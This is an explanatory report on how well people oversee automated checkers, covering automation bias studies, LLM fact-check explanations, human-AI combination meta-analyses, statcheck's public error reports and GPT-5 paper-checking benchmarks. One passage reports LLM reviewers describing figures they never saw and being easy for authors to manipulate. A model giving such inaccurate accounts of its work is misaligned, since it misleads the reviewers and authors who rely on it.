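Having people review only the flagged claims saves money only if they judge the flags correctly. People who work with software tend to accept its output without seeking or weighing other evidence, which psychologists call automation bias. It leads to errors of omission, when a person misses a problem that the software also missed, and errors of commission, when a person follows the software though it is wrong. In the example of 1,000 claims, the 5 false claims the checker passed could lead to errors of omission, and the 95 true claims it flagged could lead to errors of commission.

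### Students and pilots in flight simulators

The distinction comes from research on cockpits. In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick had students perform a simulated flight task with or without a computer that announced events and recommended responses. Skitka describes the set-up in *Automation*, a report for NASA. The 80 students used a joystick to follow a moving target while watching a map and four gauges. They had to press a button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a marked point, which happened 100 times. The computer failed to announce six of these events and gave six wrong instructions. The researchers had told the students that the computer could be wrong but that the gauges and map were always right.

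Students with the computer missed 41% of the six unannounced events, compared with 3% for students without it. When the computer gave a wrong instruction, students followed it 65% of the time, although the instruments on the same screen contradicted it. Reviewers who accepted false alarms at that rate would remove about 62 of the 95 true claims in the earlier example, though judging a claim takes longer than pressing a button.

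The computer still helped overall. Students who had it responded correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with 84 for those without it. They gave about 11 more correct responses when the computer was right and about 6 fewer when it was wrong. But the computer alone was right on 88 events, so the students who used it did better than it by only about one event.

The students underestimated the computer, thinking on average that it announced 81% of events when it announced 94%. Students who thought it missed more events tended to follow fewer wrong instructions.

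In a second experiment, Skitka's group tested some common safeguards on 144 students. Some worked alone and others in pairs, and half saw the word "Verify" beside every instruction. Working with a partner, seeing the prompt, or being told that they must verify the instructions didn't significantly reduce how often students followed wrong instructions or missed unannounced events. Teaching them about automation bias helped a little. Those students followed 2.6 of the six wrong instructions on average, compared with 3.8 after ordinary training, but they missed just as many unannounced events. The partners also had multiplication problems to solve, so a second reviewer with nothing else to do might catch more.

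Professional pilots can make the same mistakes. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics* (2000) describes simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco in which a computer falsely reported an engine fire. The researchers had reminded the pilots that five other indicators could confirm a fire, but nearly all the pilots shut down the engine. Afterwards, these pilots said the computer's message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire.

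Mosier, Skitka and colleagues found in *Automation bias* that holding pilots accountable during the experiment did not significantly affect their performance. However, *Decision Making In A High-Tech World* reports that students and pilots who felt accountable for how they used the automation verified it more and made fewer errors. Feeling accountable may not be the cause, since conscientious people may both feel more accountable and check more. Either way, an organisation cannot assume that naming someone as responsible for a text will make that person check it more carefully.

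### Convincing explanations of wrong verdicts

A flight computer gives short instructions, but a language model can also generate arguments for its verdict. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) tested the effect of such arguments on 80 crowdworkers, using GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. Each participant judged 20 claims, half of them false. Other people had written the claims from Wikipedia articles and tried to make them hard to judge.

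Participants who saw only the claims were right 59% of the time. Those who read GPT-3.5's explanations were right 74% of the time and took about a minute per claim. Those who read ten Wikipedia paragraphs instead were right 73% of the time but took two and a half minutes per claim. GPT-3.5 alone was right on 78% of the claims, so participants would have done slightly better by copying its verdicts.

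The averages conceal how much the explanations helped when GPT-3.5 was right and how much they hurt when it was wrong:

| What participants saw with the claim | Accuracy where GPT-3.5 was right | Accuracy where GPT-3.5 was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 49% |
| Wikipedia paragraphs | 79% | 54% |
| GPT-3.5's explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Paragraphs and explanation | 87% | 43% |
| Arguments for both verdicts | 73% | 56% |

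People who read a wrong explanation did worse than people who had no help. Many said that the explanation looked convincing, especially when it contained quotations, or that they knew nothing about the topic. Those who caught a wrong explanation most often noticed that it contradicted itself. For example, GPT-3.5 labelled a claim about where the judge Charles Evans Hughes died and was buried false, then gave details that confirmed it. Newer models probably contradict themselves less often, so people would have their most useful clue less often.

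The best kind of help depends on how often the model is right. According to the figures in the table, people judge claims more accurately with an explanation than with the Wikipedia paragraphs if the model is right about more than 70% of claims. If the model were right about 95% of claims and people responded as they did in 2023, readers of the explanations would be right about 84% of claims and readers of the paragraphs about 78%. But readers of the explanations would do 11 percentage points worse than the model, because they would reject 13% of its correct verdicts. A more accurate model therefore makes explanations more useful, but it also strengthens the case for letting the model check claims alone.

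People on social media often see fact-checks they didn't ask for. *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment* tested their effect on 2,159 Americans, who each saw 40 political headlines, half of them true. The researchers measured discernment, the share of true headlines a person believes minus the share of false ones. Fact-checks from GPT-3.5 did not improve it, while fact-checks written by people raised it by 18 percentage points.

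Most of that gain came from people believing more of the true headlines. GPT-3.5 could hardly have had the same effect, because it rated only 3 of the 20 true headlines as true, 4 as false and 13 as uncertain. Belief in those four fell by about 13 points. The experiment compared a poor checker with much better ones, so it doesn't show how people would respond to human and AI fact-checks of equal quality.

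### When people and software do better together

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (both figures are Hedges' g).

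The result depended strongly on whether the person or the AI was better at the task. When people were better, the combination did better than either alone (g = 0.46), but when the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54). One group of researchers used the same experimental design for several tasks. In classifying pictures of birds, people were right 81% of the time and the AI 73%, and together they reached 90%. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time and the AI 73%, and together they reached 69%.

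Vaccaro and her co-authors suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at knowing when to overrule the software. If so, a reporter who knows a town well should benefit from checking software when judging claims about its council. But the same reporter could make the results worse by overruling a database lookup on whether a court case exists.

In more than 95% of the human-AI systems in the analysis, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. This is the usual way to apply the view that software may search but people must decide. If accuracy is the aim, the results support the arrangement only for claims that people judge better than the software does.

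Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, with 1,955 results from 420 papers, and found the same pattern. People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (g = −0.35). The second figure comes from only 171 results, because most experiments did not test the AI by itself.

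AI agents found the papers and extracted the numbers for this update. The researchers checked samples of 30 papers at each stage and had a model from another family check more. They concede that different models may make similar errors, and people have not verified most of the work. One reason to trust the update is that it agrees with the 2024 analysis, which people carried out on an almost entirely different set of studies.

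### Changing what reviewers see

A checking tool can show reviewers the evidence and withhold its verdict. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind study, compared kinds of AI help for people checking facts in AI output. Help improved their accuracy, but they relied on the AI too much when it showed its verdict, explanation and confidence. Showing only search results and evidence led to more appropriate trust.

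*To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) describes a similar result for people checking AI-generated answers against a source document. Participants given the most relevant passages worked faster than those given the whole document, and did about as well. Those given a language model's explanation of whether the source supported the answer were also fast, but they relied on it too much and lost accuracy. Long answers could make this worse. A magazine that wants people to perform support checks would therefore be safer using software to find the passage and letting the fact-checker judge it.

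Adding passages to an explanation may not be enough to keep people from accepting its errors. In the experiment by Si and colleagues, participants who saw both took as long as those who saw only the passages, but where GPT-3.5 was wrong, they were right 43% of the time, compared with 54% for those who saw only the passages. These groups had 16 people each, so the size of the difference is uncertain. People may also ignore the evidence. *Show me the evidence* (2026) notes that in earlier studies few participants inspected the sources behind an AI's answers.

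Tools can also present arguments both for and against a claim. In Si's experiment, this raised participants' accuracy from 35% to 56% where GPT-3.5's ordinary explanation was wrong, but lowered it from 87% to 73% where the explanation was right. Because GPT-3.5 was usually right, participants lost more accuracy than they gained. Presenting both sides could still be worthwhile for claims about allergens.

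People who judge a claim before seeing the software's answer should notice a disagreement more easily. In *Confirmation bias* (2025), participants estimated how likely an answer was to be correct, discussed the question with a language model and then estimated again. They moved less towards the model's answer when it was wrong than when it was right. In an exploratory analysis, those who had also seen arguments for both answers were more accurate when the model was wrong. But the researchers found no evidence that people who had talked to the model were more accurate than the model alone.

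A first judgement is also worth little without evidence, since Si's participants were right only 59% of the time when they saw only the claim. It may be most useful as a record. A publisher that stores reviewers' judgements from before and after they see the software's verdict can count how often they switched from a right answer to a wrong one.

Showing people the AI's uncertainty has had mixed results. In the 2024 analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, displaying the AI's confidence made no significant difference on average. In the headline experiment, people became 9 percentage points more likely to believe a false headline when GPT-3.5's answer was uncertain, perhaps because they took "unsure" to mean "possibly true". *Show me the evidence* suggests explaining the uncertainty instead, for example by pointing out inconsistencies in the AI's output, which would at least show a reviewer where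 to look.

Jain and colleagues also used the AI's confidence to decide how to combine its ratings with people's, and the combined ratings were better than either alone. A publisher could similarly let software settle the claims it rates with high confidence and give people the rest, at the risk that nobody reviews the software's high-confidence mistakes. According to *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026), which builds on this work, the gains from combining people and AI depend on their making different errors and on a way to exploit the difference. The 2026 update by Vaccaro and her co-authors also found better results when people and AI did different parts of a task, but it could not establish that dividing the work was the cause.

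### Readers who choose their own tools

In most of these experiments, the researchers decided what help people received. In *Fact-Check Your Information (FYI)*, Thinh, Du and colleagues (2026) let 22 participants choose which help to use. Participants read an article about the film industry with six planted claims, of which three were correct, two were misleading and one could not be settled from the data. A browser extension offered an automatic verdict, a chatbot, a table of 1,724 films and a tool for drawing charts.

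Many participants checked the AI's work. Nine typically began with an AI tool and confirmed its answer by hand, six worked by hand first, and four did both in parallel. Participants opened the chart tool 55 times after the automatic check had finished. One participant switched to using mainly charts after the automatic check gave a wrong verdict.

The participants' average confidence in their verdicts was also high, at 6.35 out of 7. Yet seven of the 22 did not call any claim misleading, and three approved every claim they judged. Some of them may have skipped the misleading claims or called them unverifiable. Ten participants stopped checking when several tools agreed, although two of the four tools used AI and could have made the same mistake.

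The study had no control group, so it cannot show whether the extension made anyone more accurate. All the participants had degrees, and most used AI daily and had experience with charts. They also explained their reasoning aloud to researchers, which probably made them more careful than someone casually reading the news.

### Whether people trust human and AI checkers equally

In *When an AI Says It Is False*, Liao, Lee and colleagues (2026) showed 291 Americans headlines in simulated social-media posts that carried fact-checks attributed to either AI or people. The fact-checks cited contradicting evidence, pointed to suspicious wording or gave no explanation. Penn State summarises the experiment in *Users trust AI and human fact-checkers equally, but for different reasons*.

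Participants trusted AI and human checkers about equally. They thought AI was more objective and precise than people but lacked human judgement, and these beliefs offset each other. They preferred AI for spotting warning signs in the wording and people for piecing evidence together. S. Shyam Sundar, one of the researchers, thinks they may be mistaken about the second task, because AI can sift evidence from many sources much more efficiently.

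Other experiments found differences between political groups. University of Colorado Boulder's *AI fact‑checking works, but mostly for progressives* (2026) reports on two experiments in the United States and Britain during the 2020 and 2022 news cycles. AI fact-checkers reduced belief in false news more than human ones, but mainly among progressives, while conservatives responded about equally to both. *Can professional or AI fact-checking protect trust in journalism?* (2026) describes a study of 526 participants in which attributing a fact-check to AI made it no more effective, even among people who strongly believed that machines are objective. Partisans disagreed less about the fact-checker's credibility when they were told how the check was done.

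These experiments measure what people think of a checker, which may not match how well it works. Someone who trusts AI and human checkers equally is making a mistake if one is wrong twice as often. Publishers therefore can't rely on readers to discount a weak checker's verdicts.

### From the laboratory to the newsroom

A human check is nominal if someone approves a text without forming a judgement of their own. The experiments give good evidence that this can happen even when the person has the means to check. The students had accurate instruments and a warning about the computer, and the pilots knew that the fire message was not enough. This supports Green's criticism of policies that rely on human overseers to catch an algorithm's mistakes. An inspector checking whether a publisher's review is more than nominal should ask what reviewers see before they decide and how often they rightly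 overrule the software.

The experiments are much weaker evidence about how many errors a professional fact-checker would miss. Most participants were students or crowdworkers who spent a few minutes or less on each item, had little to lose by being wrong, and could not do any reporting of their own. The pilots were professionals, but an engine fire requires a quick decision, whereas an editor can usually hold a doubtful sentence until the next day.

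The language models in the most detailed experiments are also out of date. GPT-3.5 was wrong about 22% of the claims in Si's experiment, so a participant who judged 20 claims saw four or five wrong verdicts on average. If a newer checker were wrong about 2%, two thirds of participants would see no wrong verdicts in 20 claims. To measure how well people catch such rare errors, researchers would need to plant some or run much longer sessions. They would also need longer sessions to measure how carefully a reviewer reads the next verdict after several hundred correct ones in a row.

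## Software that looks for errors in published research

Medical journals planted errors in papers to test their reviewers long before language models existed. *What errors do peer reviewers detect* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2008) describes a trial that enrolled 607 reviewers at the *BMJ*, a British medical journal. The researchers sent them the same three papers, each with nine major and five minor errors of method. The reviewers found an average of 2.58 major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third, or about 30% of the major errors. According to *Keep calm and carry on*, between 418 and 522 people reviewed each paper, so a few careless readers can't explain the low averages.

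Reviewers most often noticed biased randomisation, a fault in how a trial assigns patients to treatments. More than 60% of reviewers who rejected a paper identified it, compared with fewer than 40% of those who did not reject the paper. Neither face-to-face training nor a self-teaching package made much difference. Cochrane, an organisation that summarises medical evidence, later reviewed ten studies and also concluded that training may slightly improve error detection.

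Journals usually ask several people to review a paper. If three reviewers each independently found 30% of the errors, together they would find about 66% (1 − 0.7³). They would find fewer if they tended to miss the same errors.

Error counts can understate what reviewers see. In an earlier *BMJ* experiment, the editor put eight errors into a paper, and no reviewer reported more than five. In a letter in Times Higher Education, *Peer review not yet sunk* (2015), one of those reviewers explained that he had listed three fatal flaws and offered to look for more if the editor wanted. But reviewers stopping early cannot explain all of the low scores in the later trial, because those who did not reject the papers found fewer errors than those who rejected them.

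### How statcheck works

Some errors can be found with arithmetic alone. Retraction Watch's *Making error detection easier* (2015) recounts that psychologists had been checking the statistics in published papers by hand, which took a huge amount of time. Sacha Epskamp, then a master's student in Amsterdam, set out to automate the work, and he and Michèle Nuijten released a program called statcheck.

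Statcheck searches a paper for significance tests in the format of the American Psychological Association (APA). It reads the test statistic and the degrees of freedom, calculates the p-value that follows from them, and compares this with the p-value in the paper. In an invented example, a paper reports:

t(28) = 1.90, p = .03

The test statistic, 1.90, measures a difference relative to its uncertainty. The degrees of freedom, 28, depend on the number of participants. The p-value is the probability of a result at least this extreme if there were no real effect. A t of 1.90 with 28 degrees of freedom gives a p-value of about .07, so statcheck would flag the line. Researchers usually call a result significant if its p-value is below .05, so the recalculation would also change the conclusion, which statcheck's developers call a gross inconsistency.

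The flag could still be wrong. The recalculated p-value counts extreme results in both directions, but researchers who predict the direction in advance sometimes count only one. That halves the p-value to about .03, which matches the printed value. *Data sharing upon request and statistical consistency errors in psychology* lists such one-tailed tests, corrections for multiple testing and misread decimal points among the possible causes of false alarms. For that study, researchers ran statcheck on 394 papers and checked every flag by hand.

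Statcheck misses results that aren't reported in APA style. *Evaluation of JATSdecoder as an automated text extraction tool for statistical results* describes a validation test in which statcheck extracted only 648 of 1,120 results. Statcheck also can't detect whether researchers chose an unsuitable test or invented their data.

Nuijten, Hartgerink and colleagues (2015), in *The prevalence of statistical reporting errors in psychology (1985–2013)*, applied statcheck to more than 250,000 p-values from eight journals. Half of the papers with significance tests contained at least one inconsistent p-value, and one in eight contained a gross inconsistency. *Research practices and statistical reporting quality in 250 economic psychology master's theses* gives the much lower rates per p-value, which were 9.7% for inconsistencies and 1.4% for gross inconsistencies.

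Gross inconsistencies were more common among results reported as significant. This may be because authors check disappointing results more carefully than welcome ones, though deliberate misreporting would produce the same pattern.

### Fifty thousand public reports

In 2016 Chris Hartgerink, a doctoral student at Tilburg University, ran statcheck on more than 50,000 psychology papers and posted a report on each to PubPeer, a website for discussing published research. Retraction Watch's *Here's why more than 50,000 psychology studies are about to have PubPeer entries* explains that he posted a report even if statcheck had found nothing wrong, and that the authors received an email. Motherboard found the early reactions fairly calm, and some authors shared their clean reports on Twitter. According to PsychOpen, a publisher of psychology journals, others felt denounced, especially since some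 of the flags were false.

The German Psychological Society (2016) objected that statcheck could not handle corrected p-values. The society also argued that a public flag immediately damages a researcher's reputation, and that nobody can revoke a PubPeer report that turns out to be a false alarm.

Statcheck's developers replied in *Response to Statement by the Executive Board of the German Psychological Society* (2016). They understood one of the Society's main concerns to be that the program's sensitivity (recall) and specificity (the share of correct results it leaves unflagged) were unknown. Hartgerink responded separately and accepted that statcheck sometimes makes mistakes, "as any program or human does". He was already rescanning the papers with a newer version.

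A person could have checked each flag before Hartgerink posted it. If half of the 50,000 papers had flags and each paper took ten minutes, the checking would have taken one person about 4,200 hours, or more than two years of work. Requiring this would probably have ended the project or made it much smaller, and readers would not have learned about the real errors.

Asking the authors first would have taken less work. In the invented example, the author knows at once whether the t-test was one-tailed, while an outsider has to search the paper for a clue. Hartgerink could have emailed the reports, waited a month and posted them with any replies. The authors had a stronger claim to a chance to reply than to a check by a third person.

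The wording of a report matters too. If the authors ran a one-tailed test, "the two-tailed p-value is .07" is still true, but "this paper contains an error" is false. Even neutral wording could look like an accusation on PubPeer, which people associated with exposing fraud.

Journals can avoid much of this dispute by running statcheck before publication. Since 2017, PsychOpen has run it on every research article it accepts and asked authors to correct any inconsistencies. *Implementing statcheck during peer review is related to a steep decline* covers more than 7,000 articles and reports that inconsistencies fell steeply at two journals that adopted the program. The study was not randomised, so other changes at those journals may have contributed to the decline.

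### A GPT-5 checker for whole papers

Statcheck applies a few formulas to one kind of sentence. A language model can also look for faults in proofs, tables and definitions, though its results on proofs are less certain than those of the proof-checking programs some mathematicians use. For *To Err Is Human* (2025), Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues built a checker from OpenAI's GPT-5 and ran it on 2,500 published AI papers.

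One copy of GPT-5 read each paper and listed objective mistakes, such as wrong calculations, invalid steps in proofs and contradictions between text and tables. A second copy rechecked the list, removed apparent false alarms, and marked mistakes that might change a result or mislead a typical reader. Both had instructions to ignore matters of opinion, such as whether the work was original.

The papers came from two large conferences, ICLR and NeurIPS, and a journal, TMLR:

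| Source | Papers | Flags per paper | Papers with a potentially serious flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICLR, 2018–2025 | 1,600 | 4.49 | 23.8% |
| NeurIPS, 2021–2025 | 500 | 4.68 | 30.8% |
| TMLR, 2022–2025 | 400 | 5.28 | 36.0% |

Papers averaged 4.66 flags each, and only 19 had none. More than half of the flags concerned mathematics. Most were minor, but one flaw undermined three of a paper's four main theoretical results. Another paper listed a dataset of about 0.3 million pairs as having 30 million. The checker had no search tool, so the correct figure must have come from its training.

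To measure precision, the researchers examined all 316 flags in 60 papers that each had at least one potentially serious flag. They confirmed 263, or 83.2%. Many of the false alarms arose when software converted the PDF into text. In one paper, the conversion dropped a square-root sign, and the checker flagged the resulting formula as a mistake. In another case, the checker flagged a symbol that the authors used in an unusual way, although they had defined it.

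To measure recall, the researchers planted 90 mistakes in copies of five of their own papers and ran the checker on each copy three times. It found 60% of the mistakes on average, with rates ranging from 54% for wrong cross-references to 67% for mathematical mistakes.

The checker also proposed 207 corrections for 240 confirmed mistakes. Of those corrections, 157 (75.8%) were right, so it proposed a right correction for only 65% of the mistakes.

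The checker flagged an average of 3.8 possible errors per NeurIPS paper in 2021 and 5.9 in 2025. Longer appendices do not explain all of the increase, because the number also rose when the checker read only the first ten pages. But the researchers give a single precision figure for all years, so some of the increase could be false alarms.

### How many mistakes a paper contains

Precision and recall make it possible to turn the number of flags into a rough estimate of the number of mistakes:

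4.66 × 0.832 / 0.60 ≈ 6.5 mistakes per paper

Multiplying by the precision gives about 3.9 real mistakes per paper. If these are 60% of all the mistakes, the total is about 6.5. Bianchi and his co-authors don't give this total and say only that their count may be too low.

The estimate is not very reliable, because Bianchi's team judged the flags of its own checker and could read the checker's reasons while doing so. In the experiment by Si and colleagues, people often accepted a language model's wrong verdict after reading its explanation. Bianchi's team had far more expertise than those participants and rejected 53 flags, but outside judges who had read the papers first would have given a more reliable figure.

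The 60 papers were also unusual because all of them had a potentially serious flag, compared with only about 27% of the 2,500 papers. Flags in the other papers may be correct less often. If overall precision were 70%, the estimate would fall to 5.4.

Planted mistakes may also differ from natural ones. When someone changes one number in a finished paper, the correct number may still appear elsewhere and reveal the mistake. An author who misunderstood a method may have written a whole paper that is consistent with the misunderstanding. If the checker found only 40% of natural mistakes, the estimate would rise to 9.7.

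For the same reason, the checker's 60% does not show that it is twice as good as the *BMJ* reviewers, who found about 30%. Those reviewers were looking for faults in the design of medical studies and had to judge the paper as a whole, while the checker only had to list mistakes, some as simple as a wrong cross-reference.

### Tests with harder errors

In *FLAWS*, Xi, Rao and colleagues (2025) planted only errors that undermined a paper's main claims. They had GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro alter papers from a 2025 machine-learning conference, and discarded any error that the model that planted it could then find. Only about 5% of GPT-5's errors passed this and the other filters. The final collection contained 713 papers with one planted error each.

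The researchers then asked five models to list up to ten suspect passages in each paper, with the most important first:

| Model | Error in the first three passages | Error in any of up to ten |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 19.2% | 39.1% |
| DeepSeek Reasoner v3.1 | 16.3% | 35.2% |
| Grok 4 | 16.3% | 23.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 12.6% | 21.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 15.7% | 19.8% |

GPT-5 listed an average of 8.5 passages per paper, so a reviewer would have to read about 22 passages for each planted error found. Some of the other passages may have contained mistakes already in the papers, so these figures do not give GPT-5's precision.

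The filtering explains part of the gap between this 39.1% and the 60% in Bianchi's test. GPT-5 had already failed once to find the errors it planted itself. On a second attempt it found 30.9% of them, though the researchers scored that attempt more leniently.

The wording of the request also affects how many errors a model finds. In *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, Alharbi (2026) planted 145 errors in 55 papers submitted to ICLR 2026 and had two models review the papers. The models found 12.1% of the errors when asked for an ordinary review, and 22.2% when also told to compare the abstract with the results and the text with the figures.

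The models also gave poor papers good marks. Human reviewers had given the clear rejections an average of 3.4 out of 10 and the clear acceptances 6.8. When the models read only the text, they gave every group between 7.0 and 7.2. Half of these reviews described figures that the models had not seen. When Alharbi supplied the figures, the models gave higher marks and found fewer errors.

Alharbi tested Qwen2.5-VL-72B and Pixtral-Large, which were well behind the leading models by August 2026, so his detection rates are a poor guide to what a newer model would find. The effect of telling a model to look for errors is more likely to hold for newer models, because in an earlier study cited by Xi and colleagues, GPT-4 also found more flaws with that instruction than when asked for a general review.

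### AI reviews beside human ones

The growing number of submissions gives conferences a strong reason to try AI reviewers. ICLR received 1,013 submissions in 2018 and more than 19,000 for 2026, which required about 80,000 reviews. AAAI 2026, another large AI conference, added reviews written by a language model. Xi and her co-authors quote its description of them as "an additional perspective alongside traditional human expert evaluations". By that description, the AI reviews do not replace any human reviews.

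Letting software decide which papers to accept would be much harder to defend. Alharbi had one of his models act as editor and gave it the full paper and two AI reviews. Its decisions matched the conference's in 60.6% of cases. A rule that accepted every paper with an average AI score of at least 6 did just as well, so having the AI editor read the paper brought no measurable improvement. He concludes that such models can supply comments for people to consider but should not score or screen papers.

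Bianchi and colleagues propose a similar division of work, in which software points out possible mistakes and reviewers judge whether they are real and how much they matter. Judging how much a mistake matters is also difficult. Among the 263 confirmed mistakes, the checker marked 76 as potentially serious and the researchers marked 86, but both marked only 62 of the same ones. The researchers also sometimes disagreed with one another.

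The checker costs less than 50 cents per paper, so a conference with 19,000 submissions could run it on all of them for under $10,000. At 4.66 flags per paper, it would produce about 89,000 flags, of which about 15,000 would be false at the measured precision. If a reviewer needed ten minutes to check each flag, each paper would take about 47 minutes. That would add substantially to a volunteer's work and could take time away from looking for errors the software misses.

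Authors could do most of this work before they submit. They know their own notation and can dismiss many false alarms in seconds. But if they use the same checker as the conference, the conference will find little when it runs the checker again, because most of the remaining mistakes will be ones the checker tends to miss. Human reviewers would then contribute most by reading the paper before they see any flags.

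AI reviewers have other weaknesses that tests of error detection don't measure. Xi and colleagues cite research in which language models gave too little weight to novelty and were easy for authors to manipulate. Some of that research also found that models favoured well-known authors. Alharbi found no such bias in the two models he tested, whose scores and error detection hardly changed when he gave papers prestigious or obscure affiliations.

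### Who answers for a false accusation

Anyone who publicly says that a named paper contains an error is accountable for that claim. The software's output is evidence for the claim, and its strength depends on the checker's precision. If Bianchi's team had posted every flag online with the paper's title, about 1,960 of the flags would have been false at their measured precision, or nearly four false flags for every five papers. In their examples, they gave no titles, paraphrased the text and replaced the dataset's name with "XYZ". This let them estimate how common mistakes are without accusing anyone in particular.

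In the statcheck dispute, the developers, Hartgerink and PubPeer each had different responsibilities. The developers wrote the program and, as the German Psychological Society acknowledged, described it as work in progress. Hartgerink, working independently of them, chose to run it on 50,000 papers and post the results on PubPeer. Developers should tell users about a program's known faults and fix them, and a website that hosts such reports should let people attach corrections. But Hartgerink decided to publish, so he was the right person to answer for the individual reports.

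He did answer to some extent, by writing to the Society in his own name and rescanning the papers. A new version of the software can fix a systematic fault, such as misreading a symbol, but it may not help an author who needs someone to look at one unusual but correct analysis. If nobody can withdraw a report, as the Society argued, a later correction only partly repairs the damage, so people have more reason to check an accusation before they publish it.

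Liability is less certain. A court that followed the Hamburg ruling against xAI could treat an automated error report as a statement by whoever posted it. But a report that only gives a recalculated p-value may contain nothing false, even if readers draw the wrong conclusion from it.

In peer review, the author can usually reply before much harm is done, although a mistaken flag can still keep a paper from being published. Reviewers are often anonymous, so the author cannot ask the person who copied a flag into a review to justify it. The editor has to ask instead, and should not reject a paper because of a flag that nobody has confirmed.

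Requiring a person to confirm every flag before anyone hears of it would protect authors but could leave readers relying on a paper with a real mistake. A private message to the author needs little checking, since a false alarm wastes a few minutes, but a public accusation of a serious error needs much more. Bianchi's team gives an example of what a human check can add. GPT-5 had objected to a step in a proof that two different graphs, or networks of points, could never produce the same output. A member of the team then constructed two different graphs that did. Anyone with some mathematics can verify that counterexample in a few lines without relying on GPT-5.

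## Proof checkers in mathematics

When a mathematical claim has a formal proof, many experts already trust software's approval more than a human referee's. Hales (2026) explains in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* that every step of a formal proof goes back to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. A person could check such a proof in theory, but it has so many steps that a computer usually does it.

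### How a proof assistant works

A proof assistant is a program for writing and checking formal proofs. Lean is the most popular one among mathematicians, according to Taylor's *Lean for the working mathematician* (2026). Its users share a large library of definitions and proved theorems called Mathlib.

The author writes the definitions, the statement and the proof in Lean's language. According to Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática*, a large part of the software, the elaborator, then expands the author's shortcuts into a much longer proof in a minimal language. A small part, the kernel, tests each step of the longer proof against fixed logical rules and rejects the proof if any step fails. Xataka compares the kernel to an auditor, who doesn't need to understand a business to see whether its accounts balance.

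Because the kernel checks the finished proof, it makes no difference who wrote it. A wrong step should fail even if the elaborator has bugs or a language model guessed at every line. Users still need to check for the keyword "sorry", which stands in for a missing piece of proof, and for axioms added by the author, which Lean accepts without proof. A rejection is less conclusive than an acceptance, because a true theorem can have a faulty proof.

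The kernel cannot tell whether the statement is the one its author meant. Goldbach's conjecture, from 1742, holds that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. Suppose someone writes it in Lean like this:

```
∀ n : ℕ, 2 < n → Even n → ∃ p q : ℕ, p.Prime → q.Prime → p + q = n
```

The arrow means "if … then". In words, for every even number n greater than 2, there are numbers p and q such that, if both are prime, they add up to n. To prove this, choose p = 4. Since 4 is not prime, the condition is false, and in logic an "if" statement with a false condition counts as true. The kernel would correctly accept a proof a few lines long that has nothing to do with sums of primes. The author should have replaced the last two arrows with ∧, which means "and".

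### The four-colour theorem

In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken of the University of Illinois proved the four-colour theorem, which is that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that no neighbouring regions share a colour. They showed that a smallest counterexample would have to contain at least one of nearly 2,000 arrangements of regions. They then used more than 1,000 hours of computer time to show that none of these arrangements could occur in a smallest counterexample, a calculation that nobody could repeat by hand.

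In *The Four-Color Problem and Its Philosophical Significance* (1979), the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued that the computer-assisted proof of the four-colour theorem gave mathematicians a different kind of knowledge. A traditional proof is surveyable, meaning that a mathematician can read all of it and see that it holds. Anyone who accepts the four-colour theorem must also believe that a computer worked correctly, and the evidence for that is empirical, as it is in physics. Tymoczko imagined Martian mathematicians who accept results because a genius called Simon says so. He thought that people who rely on a computer reason in the same way, although they have better evidence that computers are reliable.

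Paul Teller replied in 1980 that surveying is how people find out whether something is a proof, and has no part in making it one. On this view, the computer only gave mathematicians a new way to check. The same year, Michael Detlefsen and Mark Luker pointed out that older proofs also contain long calculations, and that readers accept these on evidence that the person calculating was competent and careful.

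The parts of the proof done by hand support Detlefsen and Luker's view. Robertson, Sanders, Seymour and Thomas, who published a simpler computer-assisted proof in 1997, wrote that even those parts were so complicated that, as far as they knew, nobody had checked them all.

In 2005 Georges Gonthier completed a formal proof of the four colour theorem in the proof assistant Coq. Mathematicians could now rely on Coq's kernel, which people had used for many other proofs, instead of programs written for this one problem. The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko was right that their confidence is partly empirical, but so is confidence in a human referee, who is more likely than a computer to make a mistake in a long calculation.

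### The Kepler conjecture

Kepler's conjecture is that no way of packing equal spheres is denser than the way grocers stack oranges. In 1998, Thomas Hales and Samuel Ferguson announced a proof that depended on long computer calculations. According to Xataka, twelve referees for the *Annals of Mathematics* spent four years reviewing it and said they were "99% sure" it was correct.

Hales then set out to have a computer check the whole argument. He announced the project, Flyspeck, in January 2003, and it finished in August 2014. The referees had been unable to certify the proof because it was too long, even though they had more time than almost any reviewer gets. But few authors could spend more than eleven years confirming a result they already believed.

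### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

Language models have made formal proofs much easier to produce. Taylor writes that mathematicians can now use AI to verify their own papers in Lean. The same models also generate far more proofs for people to check.

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts on 372 problems, all from an unreleased model. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that the company had given the model about 4,000 problems. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* says that Lean versions of "many" of the proofs accompany the papers. According to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), about 42% of the main results had a Lean version.

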